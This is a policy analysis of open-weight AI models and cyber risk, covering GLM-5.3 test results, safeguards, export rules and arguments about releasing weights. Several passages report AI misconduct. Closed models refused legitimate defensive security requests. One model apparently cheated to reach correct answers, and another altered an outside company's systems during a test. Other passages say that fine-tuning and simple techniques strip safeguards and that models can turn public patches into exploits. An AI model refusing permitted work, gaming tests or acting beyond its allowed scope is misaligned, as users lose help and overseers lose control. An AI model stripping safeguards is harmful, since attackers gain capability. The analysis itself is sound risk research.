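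Hacking depends on skills that appear throughout the training data. To break into a system, a model has to read code, find a mistake, write a program that exploits it, and fix that program when it fails, and programmers do nearly all of this every day. A developer could therefore delete every description of an attack and still produce a model that is good at hacking. Deleting enough programming material to prevent this would leave a model that few people want. The material specific to hacking also helps defenders, who need to understand an attack to stop it. *Open Technical Problems* lists hacking and computer defence as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering training data can work.

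OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss supports this explanation. Most of the model's failures on the hacking tests came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. A developer that fixes these weaknesses to improve the model as a programming assistant will probably make it better at hacking too, whatever the developer has removed from the training data.

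The contrast with biology has limits, because laboratory work also requires general reasoning, and a model with a search tool can look up facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. But a model might help by explaining the material or applying it to a particular problem. A model ignorant of biology might also search less well than a knowledgeable one, just as human novices search less well than experts. *Open Technical Problems* says that nobody had directly tested this in large models.

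### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

The UK AI Security Institute published its assessment of the available measures in 2025. Its researchers describe their ratings as best guesses. The table summarizes their written explanations.

| Measure | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | One of the two most important measures; can resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than protections added later |
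| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Easy to undo at present, but an important area for research |
| Identifying and tracing models | Useful despite being possible to evade; hosting platforms would need to adopt it |
| Filters and monitoring supplied with the weights | Easy to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse |
| Markings on AI-generated content | Removable, but useful for studying how such content spreads |
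| Audits with full access to the model | The other most important measure; auditors can test what the model does after hostile fine-tuning |
| Staged release | Lets the developer watch how people use the model before publishing the weights |
| Checking customers' identities | Helps the developer monitor use and choose who gets access |
| Withdrawing a model from download | Cannot recall copies, but can slow their spread |
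| Keeping a high-risk model's weights private | A strong defence against many of the risks |

Of the two measures at the top, filtering reduces the danger, while an audit helps the developer find out how much remains before deciding on a release. The institute took part in the *Deep Ignorance* research, so in rating filtering highly it is partly judging its own work. It also formed that opinion before the less favourable results of 2026, which weaken the case for relying on filtering alone. Filtering is still a reasonable choice, since it takes few resources and none of the protections added after pretraining has proved clearly more durable.

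### What would count as a durable safeguard

*Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make removal too much trouble. A sensible standard is to call a safeguard durable if restoring the dangerous ability takes at least as much money, data and skill as getting equivalent help without the model. Strengthening the safeguard beyond that point would not stop an attacker, who could get the help elsewhere.

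Current methods are far from making the computation too expensive for an attacker. The attacker OpenAI imagines, who has a million dollars, could afford the $50 fine-tuning run 20,000 times. Even if a larger model made the run cost 1,000 times as much, the attacker could pay for it 20 times. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the data and skill needed, and these barriers would have to stop even the most capable attackers, since only one needs to succeed.

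A convincing test would use a model about as capable as the best open ones, since the largest language model in these filtering experiments had only 6.9 billion parameters. Independent teams would attack it with a budget like the one OpenAI assumed, using any method, including fine-tuning combined with search tools and supplied documents. The safeguard would pass if the teams could not make the model more useful for building a biological weapon than the tools and models they already had, and if the model remained good at ordinary biology and medicine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering, so even a safeguard that passed would need retesting as attacks improved.

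## Whether open weights help attackers more than defenders

People can usually remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its effect on security depends mostly on what the model can do and whether attackers or defenders make better use of it. Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Both look for flaws in software, so a model that is good at finding them could help either side.

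### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models take time to match the best closed models, and that lag is roughly how long defenders with access to the closed models have to fix flaws before attackers can download an equally good tool.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag between open-weight and frontier models in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

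The study included 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while 8 required an expert with over ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

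AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated corporate network it built, with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

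The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed.

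AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. But its simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It cautioned that it was not predicting whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

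The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it tested the closed models without their external filters so that blocked requests would not hide what those models could do.

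One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which several organisations later used on GLM-5.3. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) that is as powerful as possible. The score depends on how many of 16 abilities the exploit demonstrates, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

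GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work, but it was clearly behind both at writing exploits. CAISI later recorded 32% for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July.

### The release of GLM-5.3

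Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company trained it specifically to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model further and strengthened its safeguards.

During those two weeks, only selected partners and verified users had access to the most sensitive functions, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech among the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

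OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their restrictions are permanent, while Z.ai's were temporary. Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders, writing that the world "must also have an open shield". It acknowledged that it would lose control of the model after the release.

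The delay gave Z.ai some time to examine GLM-5.3 but left everyone else little time to prepare. A company that learned of the model from the announcement had two weeks before anyone could download it. Some open-source maintainers were already struggling to keep up with the flaws that Project Glasswing had found.

### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Four organisations outside Z.ai published tests of the model between mid-September and the end of October. CAISI published first, and Anthropic followed twelve days later with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *GLM-5.3*, on the hosting company Donweb's blog, gives many of that study's figures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security firm Irregular's tests of the model on simulated attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model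 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares the results with those of American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published last, and *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, covers its study in detail.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 September | ExploitBench, best of three attempts per flaw | About 9.8 points out of 16 | About four months behind leading US models |
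| Anthropic, 29 September | ExploitBench, 410 attempts, counting only complete exploits | 50 successes (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |
| Anthropic, 29 September | 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, counting only full control of a program's execution | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: none |
| Irregular, October | 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |
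| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | ExploitBench, one attempt per flaw | 8.34 points out of 16 | Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but two government institutes without that interest also found that GLM-5.3 was very good at this task. Z.ai's own score of 54.4%, or 8.7 points out of 16, is between the two institutes' results. Anthropic's testers also found that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

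The Japanese study almost reached the opposite conclusion. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points, against 2.80 for its predecessor. The researchers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, then repeated the test. GLM-5.3 then submitted work for every task and scored 8.34. The researchers couldn't say how much each setting had contributed.

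Four weeks earlier, the same institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That conclusion fit GLM-5.2, which took complete control of V8 in none of the 41 tasks, even in the repeated test. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, which includes running any code the attacker chooses, in eight tasks. The whole test took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or $16.57 per flaw.

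ExploitBench may still exaggerate how well the model would do against real targets. V8 ran without the sandbox that normally stops an attacker who takes over part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. Irregular found evidence of this problem in a separate test, which used flaws it had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used remembered code, so memory may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their scores.

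Memory of known flaws can't explain everything GLM-5.3 has found. Over a day, one of Anthropic's experts spent less than an hour of their own time directing the model at the JavaScript engine of a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

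GLM-5.3 was less impressive at carrying out whole attacks. Irregular's simulations required it to choose a route into a network, move between machines and recover when something went wrong. It completed three of the 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra did much better in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. An attacker who wants a model to work through an entire network without help would probably still prefer the best closed model, if its developer let them use it.

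Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because testers measure different skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI estimates the lag at four months. By either estimate, defenders have less than a year to use their head start.

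### Turning published fixes into attacks

Repairing a flaw can help an attacker. Mozilla, for example, adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it sends the updated browser to users. An attacker who studies the change can work out what was wrong with the old version, which users still have. Security specialists call the time between the public fix and the update the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked alone. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements,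 so the model had to recognise which changes concerned security.

GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The attack could have stolen files, saved passwords or login cookies from anyone who opened the attacker's web page. Each attack cost around $1,000 in computing. The model took 12 to 48 hours per version, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Epoch AI alerted Mozilla, which fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

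This is stronger evidence of a danger to the public than the scores on ExploitBench. The target was a complete browser with its sandbox, and the fixes were newer than the model, so it couldn't have learned about them in training. The experiment also used information that any attacker can get. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would have to persuade people to visit the page.

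The same approach failed on Chrome, though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. A software company's own practices therefore seem to make a difference. Epoch AI advises developers to get fixes to users sooner and avoid closing several flaws at once when an attacker could combine them. A company can take both steps without having a better model than the attacker, though it would have to change how it releases software.

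### What defenders gain

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders is from July 2026, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Andrew Ng reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that, during his team's routine security work, Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's requests. Such refusals are hard to avoid because an investigator may have to show the model an attacker's code and ask how it works, and a filter can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker by the request alone.

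Vetted access would avoid many of these refusals, but a company has to get approval before it needs help, and a victim may not have thought to apply. The Hugging Face case, which Ng also cites in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, is therefore a good argument for having a capable open model available in an emergency.

Hugging Face's investigation is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable model than for publishing one like GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Reading logs evidently takes less hacking ability than writing advanced exploits. If that is true of most defensive work, developers could give defenders much of what they need by publishing models at about GLM-5.2's level. Defenders who want to find obscure flaws before attackers do would still benefit from a stronger model.

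SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Some were about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium-to-high severity, whereas Axios says that more than 1,000 were high or critical. This disagreement makes it difficult to compare the total with Project Glasswing's, which counts only high and critical flaws. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

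Z.ai reported these results when it announced GLM-5.3, two weeks before it published the weights, so they are a benefit of building the model and sharing it with partners, not of letting everyone download it. Z.ai could also provide the scans it has offered to open-source maintainers through a hosted service, without publishing the weights. Among defenders, publishing the weights mainly helps those who were not partners or who need to work privately.

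With public weights, defenders can also study the model that attackers are likely to use. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes that companies use tests of open models to help decide which flaws to fix first. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity and by whether attackers are known to exploit them. The institute would add evidence that an open model can write a working exploit for the flaw. A team would then check whether it uses the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software, and whether the fix is in place. The institute hasn't tested whether this approach leads to better decisions.

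Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from finding the same flaw. A software developer can write one fix for every customer, but an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. Models like GLM-5.3 help both sides find flaws faster, but defenders also have to write, test and distribute the fixes. Open weights are therefore likely to help attackers most against organisations that update slowly, and to help defenders most where they control their own code and can update it quickly.

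A writer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should concentrate on improving the security of their own and companies' systems. That work is useful whether or not developers publish weights. Delaying criminals' access may still help, because the work takes time.

### Attacks since the release

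On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than creating a new kind of danger. According to Donweb's article, he also noted that public information linked most documented attacks involving AI to closed models.

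Lambert considered this a test of the people who had warned about open models, because they had in effect predicted serious harm. Some of the warnings were strong. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Other warnings were less specific about timing, and five weeks without a known catastrophe can't refute them.

Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". The affected software included GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code. Reports of hacking also increased. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view, "but I'm nervous about it". He expected an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it.

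The disclosures are ambiguous evidence. When a researcher reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, defenders are winning, even though the count of known flaws goes up. The same report can help an attacker who reaches unpatched systems first. Reports from public authorities are more useful because they concern actual attacks:

- **Britain.** The National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.
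- **Japan.** The privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Officials and experts suspect AI in many of the cases.
- **United States.** On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

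Only the British agency's findings, as the press describes them, mention open models. The Japanese and American reports concern AI in general, and none of the three ties a particular attack to GLM-5.3. The British findings are still significant because they indicate that attackers have some use for open models. But they also mention resold access, which may well include closed models, and they don't include the number of attacks that involved open models or resold access.

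A few reports are more direct. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent's software can be open even if the model behind it is closed, so this doesn't prove that the attackers used open weights. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked. The victims paid for the hardware in those cases, so the cost of running a large model was not much of an obstacle.

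The timing fits the view that GLM-5.3 made attacks easier, since Z.ai published the weights around the end of August and the British agency dates the increase to September. But closed models were also improving, the large number of disclosed flaws gave attackers new targets, and criminals had more experience with AI tools. Some of the increase would probably have happened without GLM-5.3.

### Why private use is hard to trace

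When attackers use a hosted model, investigators can match the developer's logs to the attack. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, the developer has no such logs. The victim sees the commands that reached its network, but these may look the same regardless of which model wrote them or whether a person did.

The public record is therefore biased towards closed models. Investigators would identify closed models more often even if attackers used open and closed models equally often. Lambert may be right that most documented attacks involve closed models, but this is weak evidence of which models attackers prefer.

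The bias could get worse as models run on private servers improve. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to supervise teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack. He notes that Anthropic has already documented such operations. Anthropic could document them because the attackers used its model. The same operation run with GLM-5.3 on a private server might leave nothing for a developer to find.

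A calculation with invented numbers shows how little can be learned from a lack of known attacks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 will contribute to serious attacks within five weeks. If it does, suppose there is only a 20% chance that anyone will trace an attack to the model and announce it in that time. Five weeks pass without an announcement. That would happen 80% of the time if there were such attacks, and always if there were none, so the chance that they occurred is now:

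(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The probability has fallen only from 50% to 44%. If the chance of a public announcement had been 90%, as it might be for a closely monitored hosted model, the same silence would have reduced the probability to 9%.

In this example, the lack of reported attacks makes hidden attacks slightly less likely, and someone who claims that open models are causing great harm still has to produce some evidence of it. People would also notice large-scale harm, such as hospitals or power grids failing much more often, even if they couldn't identify the models involved. The longer such failures don't occur, the less plausible the most alarming predictions become.

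An increase in attacks is similarly hard to interpret. Japan's breach reports could have risen because of open models, closed models or a few flaws in widely used products. Investigators could narrow down the cause by recording any model files they find on machines that attackers have rented, hijacked or left behind. Hosting companies could report how often they close accounts for hacking with open models. Both methods would miss attackers who use their own hardware, but they would produce a minimum figure.

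Controlled trials would help determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights, which incident reports can't settle. Researchers could give an attacking team and a defending team the same open model, then repeat the exercise with an older model and see which side improved more. The defenders would need to do their whole job, including installing patches on systems in use. The existing tests of GLM-5.3 measure only how well it attacks, so even accurate scores can't show which side gains more from its release.

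## Whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

A developer that expects its model to help attackers may still see little point in withholding the weights. If another developer will publish an equally capable model within months, attackers will get what they need anyway, and the cautious developer will have lost users for nothing.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applies this reasoning to governments and says they should prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. His example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS examined the hacker's files and found that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 had flagged one request and Opus had flagged nine. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own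 computer. That may be true of routine hacking, but a developer who withholds a much stronger model still withholds abilities that Qwen 3.6 doesn't have.

### The events of June 2026

Anthropic received the US order to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, the founder of Z.ai announced on X that GLM-5.2 would launch at 5:21 that evening, "at this special moment". The founder also called the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" deeply regrettable, according to a reader's copy of the post in the forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*.

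*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this "the market's reply" and says that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open licence that day. But on 13 June Z.ai gave access only to its paying subscribers. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) and NVIDIA (2026) both date the weights to 16 June, so the public could not download the model until four days after the order.

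Nobody trains a large model in four days, so the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. It may not have affected the timing either, since Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* notes that Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 in the same two steps in March. The clearest effect was on Z.ai's marketing. The model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises "no regional limits".

GLM-5.2 was also far weaker at writing exploits than even the earlier Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, released in late August, supports the argument better because it came close to Mythos Preview.

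The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. Anthropic had similarly said that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same minor software flaws that had apparently prompted the order. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government also still sought to restrict models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

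### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model can be worthwhile even if a rival is certain to publish an equal one. As an invented example, suppose that publishing would add $30 million of expected harm a month and that the rival will publish in five months. By withholding, the developer avoids $150 million of expected harm. If defenders use those months to repair enough software to cut the later harm to $20 million a month, the delay also avoids $10 million in each month after the rival publishes.

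The length of the delay depends on who withholds their weights. In June, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. A company at the frontier can therefore give defenders several months. A company in the middle of a closely matched group may give them only a few weeks. Moonshot published Kimi K3 about six weeks after GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. So the argument that withholding is pointless is weakest for the developers with the most dangerous models.

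If a rival would soon release an equally good model, a developer's own release adds less benefit as well as less harm, because researchers, small companies, attackers and everyone else could use the rival's model instead. A developer that dismisses the harm of its release on these grounds should discount most of the benefits too. It can still count benefits that the rival's model would not provide, such as better documentation or a more permissive licence.

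### Whether rivals follow an example

A developer's restraint could also change what its rivals do. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work after Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their own strongest models, so it may have been following their example. But developers often wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights 11 days later. Z.ai's delay was only slightly longer, and it ended in publication. This one case is at most evidence that a developer will copy a short delay, not that it will copy a decision to withhold weights permanently.

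A calculation shows how many rivals would have to follow. Suppose four other developers could each publish an equally dangerous model within a year, and each has an independent 60% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%

If one of the four follows the cautious developer's example and never publishes, the chance of a release is still 93.6%. If all four become cautious enough that each has only a 20% chance of publishing, it falls to 59%. Restraint by one or two companies therefore does little to prevent a release, though it may postpone one. A rule or agreement that covers all of them can reduce the chance much more.

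The argument that others will publish anyway becomes circular when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies each publish because they expect the other four to. All five predictions come true, but only because all five companies acted on them. Each may be right that it could not have stopped the others alone, but together they could have prevented the outcome they all predicted. The argument is therefore a poor objection to a rule that would bind all five. A developer can avoid the circularity by counting only weights that are already public, as the NTIA's test does.

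Governments use the argument too. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a belief in Washington that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. They reply that China has regulated AI for years, and that more than 700 generative models had completed the filing it requires by the end of 2025. Beijing also discouraged its own laboratories from buying NVIDIA's H200 chips, which are better than the Chinese alternatives. This is good evidence that China will accept some disadvantages for the sake of control. But Beijing also wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, and its filing system has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights.

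### The case for publishing safer models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because, if American companies stop publishing, the rest of the world will build on Chinese models that may be more dangerous. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. Singapore has based its national model on Qwen. Sharma compares China's approach, in which companies give away the weights and sell the products around them, to Huawei's in telecoms.

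Hedlin thinks the United States is well placed to develop better safeguards because it has leading safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects negotiations to be easier if both countries publish frontier models, because each would be giving up something comparable. He makes three proposals:

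- The government would promise to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars.
- Federal agencies that need models they can adapt or host themselves would give preference to secure American open ones.
- Closed developers would sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

The first proposal is the most useful for safety, because a developer would be paid only if its model met the standard. The third would give a distilled model a documented teacher, which would prevent some disputes over its origin.

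Releasing a safer model doesn't remove a more dangerous one from the internet, which weakens Hedlin's case. Although a hospital may choose the American model for its safeguards, an attacker can still choose whichever model has the fewest. Current safeguards also don't survive determined tampering, so a highly capable American model could become the attacker's best option. The proposal would do more to protect ordinary users and American influence than to prevent deliberate misuse, at least until researchers find safeguards that withstand tampering.

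### American rules on publishing weights

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a developer generally needs no export licence for published weights. Technology or software counts as "published" if the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first export controls on model weights. The controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning counted towards this total and that the rule did not cover published weights. The law firm warns that an open-weight model's licence determined whether it qualified as published. A gated download, open only to approved applicants, might therefore not have qualified.

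On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The exemption for published material is older than the rule and did not end with it.

In its June 2026 order, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two named models. The order did not rely on the abandoned rule. The government could thus shut down a hosted model in one evening, but would have had far less power over the same model if Anthropic had already published the weights. A developer that fears such an order therefore has a reason to publish, even though publication removes the controls the government wanted to strengthen.

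Congress could require a licence before model weights are published, but the courts might find this unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

The federal government also runs a voluntary review of new models' hacking abilities before release, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a trade group. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy finds it illogical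 to test that version less just because anyone will be able to download it.

After his article appeared, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. It remains unclear whether the accord treats open-weight models differently from closed ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and, before releasing a new model, publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law requires these disclosures but doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model.

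### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if the weights of such a model are public, its developer must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

Some of these duties are hard to carry out after publication. A developer can't see how people use private copies, so it may learn of an incident from the news. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but existing copies would remain. The developer must therefore do most of its compliance work before it publishes.

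China has no general ban on publishing weights. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering AI services to the Chinese public. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", and his next point was the need for "security and controllability". Some observers took the first remark as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and controllability.

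Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. It evidently did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because the state already monitors online communication, but thinks that a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the government was already weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

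Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese restriction on releasing weights would considerably weaken the argument that rivals will release them anyway. A developer that releases weights today because it expects Chinese companies to do so is relying on a policy that could change.

### Where controls can still act

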